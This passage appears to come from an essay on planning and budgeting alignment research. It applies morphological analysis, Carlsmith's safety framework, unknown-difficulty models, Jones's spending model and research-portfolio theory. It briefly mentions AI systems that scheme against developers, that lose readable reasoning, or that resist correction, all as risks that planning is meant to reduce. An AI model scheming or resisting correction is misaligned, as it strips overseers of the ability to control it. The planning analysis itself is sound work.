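The process ends with what the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Choice Approach* calls a commitment package, in which the group agrees what to decide now and what to leave open until a stated time. The foundation might pay for independent tests immediately, ask the official to negotiate access to other companies' results, and postpone a decision on a large interpretability centre for 18 months. This suits alignment fairly well because the group can start work without pretending that the whole strategy is ready.

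### General morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered a more mechanical procedure, general morphological analysis. A group names the main variables in its problem, lists the possible values of each, and then considers every combination of one value from each list (Ritchey, 2022, *General Morphological Analysis*).

Seven variables with six values each give 279,936 combinations, too many to examine one by one, so the group instead judges whether each pair of values from different variables can coexist. That takes only 756 judgments. Striking out a pair removes every combination that contains it, and Ritchey reports that this can shrink a typical field by 90% or even 99%. Groups strike out pairs that are contradictions in terms or too implausible in practice. They may also exclude a pair on moral or political grounds, but Ritchey warns them to do this with care and to label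 it clearly.

Suppose the foundation's group chooses three variables for alignment:

| System to align | Place to act | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Training | Tests of behaviour |
| Automated researchers | Inspection | Understanding of why it behaves well |
| Superhuman systems | Architecture | Mathematical proof |

Automated researchers are AI systems that do research themselves. Inspection means examining a finished system, and architecture means building a different kind of system. The three lists give 27 combinations.

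For example, the group might reject the pairs "superhuman with tests", because people could not judge the results, and "training with proof", because nobody knows how to derive a guarantee from a training process. Each pair occurs in three combinations and no combination contains both, so 21 remain.

| System | With tests | With understanding | With proof | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Any place | Any place | Inspection or architecture | 8 |
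| Automated researchers | Any place | Any place | Inspection or architecture | 8 |
| Superhuman systems | None | Any place | Inspection or architecture | 5 |

The group can now fix one answer and see which other answers are compatible with it. Anthropic's training experiments combine today's models, training and tests. Anyone who wants to use training on superhuman systems can only combine it with understanding, so they would have to explain why the training works. Anthropic's researchers cannot yet fully do that even for present models.

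That is useful to notice, but it follows entirely from the two exclusions, and both are open to challenge. Better methods of formal proof, for example, might justify restoring "training with proof". The group also removed only 22% of the combinations, far less than Ritchey's 90%. The exercise was small, but a larger one might have the same difficulty, because people can exclude a pair only if they know something about it, and in alignment they often don't know enough.

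The table also assumes that a plan takes one answer from each list. In practice, a developer would act in several places and accept more than one standard of evidence. Allowing any mixture of places and any mixture of standards raises the number of combinations from 27 to 147. The foundation can't tell from the table which combinations are likely to work, or even whether any will.

The most valuable part of the exercise may be the argument over the words. Ritchey calls it "garbage detection", because people discover that a concept is badly defined when they try to match it with others. One example is "superhuman with tests". A system might be far better than any mathematician and still produce proofs that a computer can check, so people can test at least that part of its work. The group was worried about work that nobody can check, and "superhuman" was a poor name for it. After this correction,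 the foundation might ask which kinds of very advanced work remain checkable, a question that none of the original nine answers would have led to.

### A structure built for AI safety

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a structure for this problem that begins with two acceptable outcomes. Both avoid a loss of control over AI. "Victory" also gains the main benefits of superintelligence, while "costly non-failure" gives up some of them.

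Carlsmith then separates what people can change from what they can't. The "problem profile", which he describes as set by Nature, consists of the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its developers, or how much performance developers would lose by keeping its reasoning readable. The "competence profile", which people can change, is the range of problem profiles our civilisation would cope with.

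The overall chance of success is the chance of avoiding failure under each difficulty profile, weighted by how likely that profile is. Suppose a planner gives a 40% chance to an easy profile, 40% to a medium one and 20% to a hard one, and thinks we would avoid failure 95%, 50% and 5% of the time respectively. The overall chance is 38% + 20% + 1%, or 59%. A project that raises the medium figure from 50% to 60% adds four percentage points, while one that raises the hard figure from 5% to 15% adds two. If the planner thought the hard profile twice as likely as the medium one, with the easy one still at 40%, the second project would be worth more.

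Carlsmith therefore advises planners to improve competence where it does the most good rather than insist on safety under every possible profile. He warns that a planner who accepts only provably safe systems may neglect duller methods that would help. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to dying if it is.

Competence depends mainly on three "security factors": the ability to develop more capable AI safely (safety progress), to track and forecast the danger (risk evaluation), and to hold back when necessary (capability restraint). Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

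An invented scale shows how the factors depend on one another. Suppose a developer's best system is at 60 and the safe limit is 70. If its evaluators wrongly put the limit at 80, the developer may build a system at 75, believing it is safe. It may also build that system knowing it is unsafe, because a rival has already reached 75. More safety research could raise the limit, but the developer would still need to know the new limit and be willing to stop there.

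Planners can also aim for intermediate milestones, which Carlsmith calls waystations, such as a global pause or safe automated alignment researchers. He reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is pessimistic about alignment, favour a pause followed by "enhanced" human labour. Enhanced labour could come from biological changes or from emulating human brains in software, and it is attractive because such researchers would start with human motives. He thinks a good waystation makes it clear why the remaining work becomes much easier.

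Carlsmith's scheme exposes two assumptions in the morphological table. All three of the group's "places to act" concern the AI system, so the table cannot include restraint, which acts on developers. The table also treats automated researchers and superhuman systems as alternatives, although one plan might use automated researchers to help align superhuman systems.

But Carlsmith's structure does not provide a lever either. "Safety progress" covers controlling an AI's motivations and limiting its opportunities to do harm, which are both goals that someone would still have to find a way to achieve. He jokingly compares his recipe to telling someone climbing Mount Everest to "keep going up, and don't fall". A funder who has put everything into one factor can still use the structure to see what is missing.

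### Whether alignment is something to solve

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* disputes the idea, suggested by both the table and Carlsmith's "victory", that the work could one day be finished. It argues that alignment is like marriage, parenting, diplomacy or running an economy, which people have to keep managing and renegotiating, because people, AI systems and the world around them will change. The essay also asks whom an AI should be aligned with and finds problems with every candidate, including individual users, shareholders, democratic majorities and the AI's developers.

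One reader replied that an automated system good at managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. This justifies the word "solve", but someone would still have to build that system and find out whether it could be trusted.

The objection is right that alignment needs upkeep. A foundation that plans for a single breakthrough will neglect monitoring, repair and the institutions that decide whose wishes count. A soft systems analyst could include this upkeep in a root definition by writing "keep an AI system correctable as people's aims change" instead of "make it aligned".

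The analogies are weaker evidence that the technical problem is misconceived. Central banks never finish managing an economy, but they can raise interest rates and watch what happens to inflation. Parents can usually notice that something has gone wrong and try again. Continuous management requires repeated actions with roughly known effects, so it doesn't remove the need for a lever. It may also be impossible if a system becomes able to resist correction.

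### Evidence that structuring helps

Most of the evidence for problem structuring methods comes from people who use them. Ackermann and Eden, two of SODA's originators, argue in *Strategic options development and analysis* (2020) that exploring a causal map makes creative solutions more likely and helps people carry them out. INFORMS cites a survey of more than 90 users of soft systems methodology, in which 63% rated their success as good or very good. We can learn little from such a survey about people who never adopted the method, or about how the same projects would have gone without it.

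*Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods* (Midgley, Cavana and colleagues, 2013) reviews the literature and concludes that most claims of success for these methods rest on researchers' personal reflections, and that very few studies compare methods. One large study compared 239 cases of public participation and found that intensive processes, such as mediation workshops, achieved more than public meetings. Midgley and colleagues find this cautiously encouraging because problem structuring is also intensive, but the study did not look at problem structuring methods separately.

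The controlled studies are small, and their results are not very favorable. In *The impact of soft OR-methods on problem structuring* (2004), Joldersma and Roelofs ran a simulation game with representatives of six Dutch municipalities, three of which used a structuring method. They found hardly any positive effects, though the method had more impact when participants were mainly exchanging information than when they were fighting over tasks or interests, where it had little. In *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making* (2019), Lami and Tavella compared student workshops that used strategic choice, soft systems methodology or neither, and found that their usefulness varied.

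Defenders can fairly say that people may behave differently in a game because it has no real consequences. Midgley and colleagues add that two real disputes are rarely similar enough for a fair comparison. Checkland went further in 1972 and argued that nobody can prove a methodology useful, because a success might have been greater without it and a failure might be the user's fault. This is true of any single case, but researchers could learn whether a method tends to help by comparing enough groups that use it with groups that don't, and six municipalities are too few.

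The result about information exchange gives some hope that workshops could help in alignment, where many disagreements are about facts. They might work less well with competing companies. A few days of workshops cost a foundation little compared with a research programme, which is a better reason to try them than the published evidence.

### Agreement and discovery

These methods were made for people who disagree about what they want but could act if they agreed. INFORMS states that success in such situations can be seen only as the parties agreeing on a course of action. One of its examples is the Notting Hill Carnival in London, where police, residents, shop owners and organisers had to agree on how to manage the risks of a street party for more than a million people. If they agree to change the procession's route, they can do so.

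In alignment, the whole group may agree and still be wrong. If nature sets the problem profile, no accommodation between the training researcher and the theorist will change it. A workshop could leave people feeling that they have made progress on alignment when they are only getting along better. Yearworth and White (2021), in *The Construction of Wicked Problems*, note that operational researchers tend to use problem structuring methods on wicked problems "without question". They want a fresh look at where the methods apply, and alignment is a good case for it.

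The remedies in the strategic choice approach have the same problem. The theorist worries that the eventual solution may resemble nothing under discussion. The approach would treat this worry as uncertainty about evidence and recommend deeper investigation. But that investigation would be alignment research itself, and the foundation still would not know what to investigate.

The methods also rely on what participants already know, and Dunn writes that what is "unrecognized and unknown cannot be understood or anticipated". Morphological analysis can combine familiar answers in an unfamiliar way, which sometimes counts as an invention, but it cannot produce an answer that requires a missing concept. Listing every combination of elevator speed, number and routing would not have led anyone to the mirrors in Ackoff's story.

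The mirror story is also the best reply. In Dunn's version, the assistant, who had kept quiet until then, suggested the mirrors during a break in a staff meeting. The idea required no new knowledge about mirrors, only that someone drop the assumption that the wait had to be shorter, and a good structuring exercise gives people more chances to do that. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes pairwise comparison as partly a check on whether the concepts are clear, which is how it worked for "superhuman".

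This is a real benefit, though nobody can say how often it will occur. Exposing a bad assumption also does not guarantee that anyone will find a better idea. The elevator engineers could have learned that boredom was the problem and still not thought of mirrors.

A foundation can improve its chances of finding new approaches by inviting people who have no stake in the current ones, and by collecting ideas anonymously so that junior staff can contribute ideas they might hesitate to raise in front of the group. It should keep a list of everything the group ruled out, recording why and what finding would reverse each decision. For instance, the group should reconsider "training with proof" as soon as someone proves something useful about a training process.

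## Deciding how much to spend when difficulty is unknown

After a foundation chooses a research question, it has to set a budget. If it knew how much each additional unit of progress would cost, it would keep funding research until the next unit cost more than it was worth. But in alignment, it may not know whether a solution will take a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple way to think about problems of this kind in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but has a cost that anyone could estimate fairly well.

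### A model built from ignorance

Suppose a problem's difficulty is the fixed amount of work needed to solve it, and doing less achieves nothing. The planner doesn't know the difficulty even roughly. Cotton-Barratt takes this to mean that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000, should hold more than about 30% of the probability.

The simplest assumption that fits is that the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

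log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

Each doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, because log(2z) = log(z) + log(2). This pattern is called logarithmic returns. The first doubling of a small field costs little, and later ones cost far more for the same gain.

In an invented example, a problem takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years to solve, with a 25% chance that the answer falls in each of the four tenfold ranges. Researchers have already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, and a funder is considering another 1,000.

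1. The failure rules out the range from 100 to 1,000. Three tenfold ranges remain.
2. The next 1,000 years take the total from 1,000 to 2,000. On a logarithmic scale this covers log₁₀(2), or 0.301 of one tenfold range.
3. The chance of success is 0.301 ÷ 3, or 10%.

This assumes that the problem has a solution. Suppose the funder initially thought there was a 30% chance it had none.

1. There was a 70% chance that the problem was solvable, and a solvable problem had a 75% chance of resisting the first 1,000 years. Multiplying these gives 52.5%.
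2. An unsolvable problem was certain to resist, which contributes the full 30%.
3. The chance that the problem is solvable is now 52.5 ÷ (52.5 + 30), or 64%.
4. The chance that the next 1,000 years succeed is 64% of 10%, or 6.4%.

After 10,000 researcher-years of failure, another 1,000 would add a tenth to the total. Log₁₀(1.1) is 0.041, and two tenfold ranges of difficulty remain, so the chance that the extra work succeeds is 0.041/2, or about 2.1%, if the problem is solvable. The table also accounts for the chance that it isn't solvable, and uses an assumed cost of $1 million per researcher-year.

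| Years spent without success | Chance the problem is solvable | Next 1,000 succeed, if solvable | Next 1,000 succeed, overall | Cost divided by overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% | 10% | 6.4% | $16 billion |
| 10,000 | 54% | 2.1% | 1.1% | $90 billion |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.43% | 0.16% | $630 billion |

A funder who thinks a solution is worth $50 billion should pay for the next 1,000 years in the first row but not in the second. So the model produces a budget if someone can put a value on success.

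### How far to trust the assumption

The funder made up the upper limit of a million. If it were 100 million, the 10% would fall to 6%, and if it were 10,000, it would rise to 30%. The result varies widely with the limit, although raising the limit a hundredfold reduces the 10% by less than half.

If the problem is solvable, a fixed limit also has the odd consequence that repeated failure makes the next doubling look more likely to succeed, only because the limit is getting closer. The chance is 10% after 1,000 years of failure, 15% after 10,000 and 30% after 100,000. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, and the general lesson still holds. If we choose its one parameter to match the example at 1,000 years, every doubling has a 9.6% chance of success, and the 2.1% after 10,000 years becomes 1.4%.

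Planners may also know more about the difficulty than the model assumes. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but a second million dollars clearly had no chance of vaccinating the world. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a known amount of routine work sets a minimum difficulty, and that a slow but certain method sets a maximum. If any alignment method would need testing on several generations of AI models, that testing sets a minimum, and small budgets will do worse than the formula suggests. Nobody knows of a slow but certain alignment method that would set a maximum.

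The first step of the calculation, where the funder learns from 1,000 years of failure, has a more serious problem. The inference is legitimate only if researchers would have recognised success, and alignment has no agreed test for it. The step also treats all effort as alike. If most of those years went into variations on one idea, their failure is strong evidence against that idea but weak evidence against the others.

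For a whole field, the logarithmic pattern may describe how returns actually behave, as well as reflect our ignorance of difficulty. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, models a field with many separate problems, about equally many in each tenfold range of difficulty, whose benefits are unrelated to their difficulty. Solving the problems in each range then takes ten times as much effort as in the one before and brings about the same benefit. Returns are approximately logarithmic whether researchers start with the easiest problems or those with the most benefit per unit of effort. If they work on everything at once, returns fall a little more slowly. In one simulation, the return on extra effort after 1,000 units was a quarter of what it had been after 200, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt also finds support for the pattern in data on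 drug approvals and on historical progress in research.

But he excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest, and alignment may be such a field. Steady returns from work on the faults of present models would be welcome, but a funder could not use them to judge how close anyone was to aligning systems whose work nobody can check.

### Are most problems about equally tractable?

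Some effective altruists, who try to compare causes by how much good each dollar does, think a planner can worry less about difficulty. They define tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve on average, and take 10% as typical. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, and few problems are that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach 10%. They think most solvable problems would do much better than that with a thousand times the effort. So most problems should fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range. Importance can vary much more, so it would usually decide which problem to fund.

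Cotton-Barratt's model gives some support to the lower end of this range. For a doubling of spending to have only a 1% chance of solving the problem, the plausible difficulties would have to span 100 doublings, or about 30 orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about the difficulty of a problem they know to be solvable.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, since the narrow range follows from assuming logarithmic returns. Defenders of the claim also allow exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for those that nobody knows how to attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems in physics, despite the prizes on offer, because nobody had a way to attack them. The disagreement between the hopeful and the sceptics is roughly about whether alignment of very capable systems belongs on Hamming's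 list.

Moderate pessimism still leaves alignment within the range. A 30% initial chance that it was unsolvable only lowered the figure from 10% to 6.4%. To push it below 1%, a planner would have to be more than 90% sure that no solution exists or that nobody can attack the problem. The claim is therefore a fair reply to someone who dismisses alignment research because it looks hard. But it doesn't estimate how hard alignment is, and a planner already convinced that nobody can attack the problem has no reason to accept it.

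### The trouble with a best guess

Planning around a single best guess of the difficulty can badly misjudge a grant's chance of success. In the funder's example, the field has spent 1,000 researcher-years and the grant would add another 1,000. With the difficulty spread evenly, the grant has a 10% chance of solving the problem. If the funder instead guessed that the problem needs 1,800 researcher-years in total, the grant would seem certain to solve it, and if the guess were 50,000, the grant would seem useless.

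Advocates of a final push tend to exaggerate what it would achieve, while people who consider the field hopelessly behind overlook that the problem may be easier than they think.

Other funders' spending also matters. If they will pay for another 9,000 years before the deadline for a solution, the grant raises the final total from 10,000 to 11,000, and the chance that it makes the difference is 0.041 ÷ 3, or 1.4%. That could still justify the grant. If there is no deadline, extra money mainly brings a solution forward, so the grant's value depends on how much an earlier solution is worth.

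### Jones's model of spending against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much income people should give up to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value American agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Whether people should spend that much depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk.

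Rewritten in terms of annual spending, the risk function is

δ(s) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ˢᵀ].

Here s is the share of GDP spent each year, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives, so sT is total spending measured in years of GDP. The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending is ξ, the share of this removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate.

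In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is 10. Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending gets it below 0.5%.

At the best budget, another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the expected lives that dollar would save if spent on reducing risk. Jones writes this as u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. The left side is the value of a little more consumption now. The right side is the fall in risk from spending a little more to reduce it, multiplied by the discounted value of future life.

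Sometimes even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones calculates willingness to pay, the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Allowing for ageing and discounting, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so willingness to pay is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. He finds that people should spend nothing if

ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If ξ were a fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

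| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Share of removable risk eliminated | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| Less effective spending, ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| More effective spending, ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |
| Less removable risk, φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 33% | 0.93% |
| Half the initial risk, δ₀ = 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% | 0.39% |

The best budget rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. When ξ is low, a dollar buys too little safety to justify spending much. When ξ is high, a modest budget removes most of the removable risk, so spending more would add little. Solving Jones's equation for other values of ξ puts the peak at 15.9% of GDP, near ξ = 0.47, so his baseline is almost exactly where spending is highest. A small budget can therefore be right for opposite reasons, and a planner who doesn't know ξ can't tell which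 applies.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

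The percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income in ten-year periods but values lives in single years of income, which makes the benefit look ten times too large relative to the cost.

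If we count both in years, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget is zero. Jones chose a risk of 1% as a cautious figure, so this doesn't show that society should spend nothing. In a survey he cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline values, the corrected calculation gives about 8% of GDP a year.

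So the case for very large spending depends more on the size of the risk than Jones's results suggest, and his percentages are a poor basis for a budget. The correction doesn't change how the answer depends on ξ, and that dependence matters more for alignment.

### What ξ takes for granted

Asking what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove assumes that a lever exists, because there must be something to buy that removes the risk. Jones's curve also assumes that the lever's effect is smooth and predictable, and that the first dollar reduces risk the most. Chevalier could point to a tested way of deflecting asteroids, but Jones has no programme from which to estimate ξ, and the 0.5 is an assumption. In his August 2025 slides, Jones still lists "What are some effective mitigation strategies?" among the open questions.

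*Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, by the economist Danial Lashkari, raises a similar doubt. He says that Covid-19 had well-defined costs, while the nature of the investment is less clear for AI. He also notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how fast AI develops. In that case, their cost includes the benefits from AI that people receive late or never, which Jones's budget leaves out.

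Jones's defenders could argue that the model doesn't need a lever if each dollar buys a small chance of a complete solution rather than a small reduction in risk. The same formula would then describe a problem of unknown difficulty, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and 1 − φ would be the chance that no solution exists.

However, the formula requires an estimate of the problem's scale. With ξ at 0.5, it puts about 70% of the probability for a solvable problem within a tenfold range, from roughly 0.4 to 3.7 years of GDP. Cotton-Barratt's test for real ignorance allows 30%. Someone who is unsure whether alignment needs a thousand researchers or a million can't use a fixed ξ.

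### Why the average of the best budgets is not the best budget

The simulations try many values of ξ, but each run calculates the best budget for a planner who already knows the true value. The 8.1% is the average of those budgets, so it isn't necessarily the best budget for a planner who doesn't know ξ.

Climate economists have often made this mistake, and some have studied it. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) explain in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* that only the person running the simulations is uncertain, not the policymaker inside them. In *Optimal climate policy*, Crost and Traeger (2013) compared averages from such simulations with a model in which the policymaker does not know how much damage warming will do. The averages were wrong in size and could even be wrong about whether uncertainty called for more or less action. They could also imply cutting emissions by more while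 spending less on the cuts.

For example, suppose ξ in Jones's published equation is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds, and everything else is at the baseline. A planner who knew ξ was 0.1 would spend nothing, and one who knew it was 0.9 would spend 10.5% of GDP. Those two budgets average 5.3%, but the best budget for a planner who doesn't know ξ is 8.9%.

The best single budget is higher than the average because spending too little does more harm here than spending too much. Spending 8.9% wastes some income if ξ is 0.1, but spending too little when ξ is 0.9 gives up a large and cheap reduction in risk. A planner who used the average would lose about a tenth of the net benefit of the best single budget. With other numbers the best budget could be below the average, so there is no simple rule for adjusting the average.

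### Paying to learn first

In the same example, a planner who could find out ξ before choosing would gain about 12% more than one who had to commit to 8.9%. This extra gain is the value of information, and the planner should spend no more than that to learn ξ. The information is valuable because it would change the budget, to nothing in one case and to 10.5% in the other.

Lemoine and Rudik recommend choosing a rule for how spending will respond to what people learn, instead of fixing all future spending today. For a foundation, this could mean funding a first stage and writing down in advance which results would lead it to double the budget, hold it steady or stop funding.

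*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which models AI regulation, suggests that the savings could be large. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. He imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In his scenario, meeting the ceiling means halving that chance 5.8 times. If research is as productive as he assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the regulator needs at least 17 months or so and has 30. If research is less than 57% as productive as that, no policy can keep both promises.

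A regulator who can only rule out productivity below 69% of the assumed level can keep its guarantees with a policy that costs AI customers 13% of the value of five years of services. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed level, the cost falls to 4.1%. The cheaper policy leaves more risk because it has less margin for error. Gan took the inputs from forecasters' judgments, so these figures only illustrate how better evidence could make a guarantee affordable.

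Learning first isn't always worth much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by the same economist (Gan, 2026), compares fixed ways of dividing a laboratory's computing power. Committing to one before knowing how safety research works loses little, unless safety work also advances AI capabilities. This is compatible with the first result, because information has no value when the planner would do the same thing without it. But the comparison covers only the rules and technologies that Gan specified, and a funder who suspects that present methods may achieve nothing has more to learn.

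The quality of the evidence matters too. Suppose a research programme costs $900 million and has a 30% chance of producing something worth $2 billion. Its expected return is $600 million, so the funder should decline. Now suppose a $50 million trial would show for certain whether the programme will work. The funder would then have a 30% chance of going ahead and gaining $1.1 billion, for an expected gain of $330 million, or $280 million after paying for the trial.

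If the trial gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether or not the programme works, the average gain after costs drops to $88 million. The trial isn't worth its price if its accuracy is below about 71%. Below 66%, it would be worthless even if it were free, because the funder should decline the programme whatever the result.

Experiments on today's models can serve as the trial, but nobody knows how accurately they predict results for the far more capable systems that a large budget is meant for. This is the main weakness in the case for learning ξ. Trying one recipe on successive models, with forecasts made in advance, is worth funding first because it would show how far to trust such evidence.

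Learning also takes time, and Jones's ten years may turn out to be three. But a first round of alignment research can usually work on the problem while also showing how much progress a given amount of effort produces. It would be a mistake to commit the whole budget before seeing any results, or to spend the first round on work that doesn't help plan the second.

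## Spreading effort across approaches that may fail together

After setting a budget for the first round, a funder still has to divide it among approaches. It should usually diversify, as an investor does, but for a different reason.

An investor who holds two shares earns the sum of their returns, so the correlation between those returns affects the risk but not the average return. But someone who funds two attempts at the same problem gets little from the second success, so Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, value a pair of projects by the better of the two results.

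Suppose two projects each have a 20% chance of solving a problem. On average they produce 0.4 successes, whether or not their outcomes are correlated. But the chance of at least one success is 20% if they always succeed or fail together, 36% if they are independent, and 40% if they can never both succeed. A funder can therefore improve its chances by choosing projects that would fail for different reasons, even if it can't find a better project.

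Researchers who compete for credit or patents will not spread their effort widely enough on their own. Dasgupta and Maskin show that competition pushes rival teams towards projects that are too similar. Suppose two teams are working on a problem whose solution is worth $100 million, and they split the reward if both succeed. If they pursue the same approach, which has a 20% chance of working, they succeed or fail together, and each expects $10 million. If one team moves to an independent approach with the same odds, each expects $18 million. The move creates $16 million of value, but the team that moves gets only $8 million of it. If moving costs that team $10 million, it will stay unless a funder pays it to move.

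### Running projects in parallel

Richard Nelson (1959), then at the RAND Corporation, recommended in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the US Air Force develop several designs at once when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether its design is easy or hard to finish. A design has a 40% chance of being easy, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Finishing a hard design takes $100 million and 50 months. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

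| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper on average than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding an easy design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. When delay is also taken into account, building three is best.

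Scherer added the plan in the last row. He objects that Nelson compared parallel plans only with a single attempt, when the Air Force could also build one prototype and see the result before deciding whether to build another. This plan is the cheapest and the slowest. In Scherer's model of long shots, each with a 1% chance of success, spreading the trials over two rounds is much more profitable than running them all at once, and further rounds add little. He also finds that the number of approaches should rise with the value of a solution and the difficulty of each attempt.

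The atomic bomb is his most famous case. In 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing the material for it, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Which methods seemed most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Officials considered the centrifuge one of the best in December 1941 and cancelled its production plant less than a year later, but it eventually became the preferred method of poorer countries. Anyone who funded only the method that seemed best at the time would have had to switch repeatedly.

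Alignment meets Nelson's first two conditions, since the advance needed is large and nobody knows which approach is best. The third is doubtful because experiments on present models, though cheap, reveal much less about a far more capable system than a test flight reveals about a fighter. Nelson also assumed that even a difficult design would eventually become a working aircraft. In alignment every approach might fail, so the main reason to run several is to raise the chance that at least one works.

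### Choosing what to try first

If a funder can't afford to run every approach at once, it has to decide what order to try them in. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines Pandora facing several closed boxes, knowing what each costs to open and the odds of the prizes it might hold. She opens them one at a time and keeps only the best prize.

Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price", the guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If there is no delay, the reservation price z of a box that costs c and contains an uncertain prize x solves

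c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counted as zero when the prize falls short. Pandora should open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop when the best prize she has found is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

In his example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal odds. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, the expected value after development costs is 55.5 for alpha alone and 19.7 for omega alone.

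Yet the company should start with omega. Allowing for interest, its reservation price is 58.0, against 55.8 for alpha. If omega works, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. The difference is small, but most people would guess the opposite order. The only reason to open a box now is the chance that it will end the search, so a long shot with a large prize should often be opened early.

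For a project that yields a prize R with probability p and otherwise yields nothing, the formula becomes z = R − c/p. If every approach would solve the same problem, R is the same for all of them, and the funder should begin with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. An approach that costs $30 million and has a 10% chance of success comes before one that costs $100 million and has a 25% chance.

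Starting with omega makes sense only if the company can try alpha later. A company that could afford only one of them should choose alpha. An alignment funder with a few years before very capable systems arrive may be closer to that company's position than to Pandora's.

Weitzman also assumed that the prizes are independent and that no new boxes appear. If the prizes are related, Pandora learns something about the others when she opens one box. He thought it plausible that she should favour the boxes she would learn the most from, but he could not turn this into a simple rule. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts his method by recalculating the reservation prices after each opening. This requires knowing which prizes tend to occur together, and alignment planners know very little about which approaches tend to succeed together.

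### Ten approaches and one assumption

Suppose a funder supports ten approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one works is 65%.

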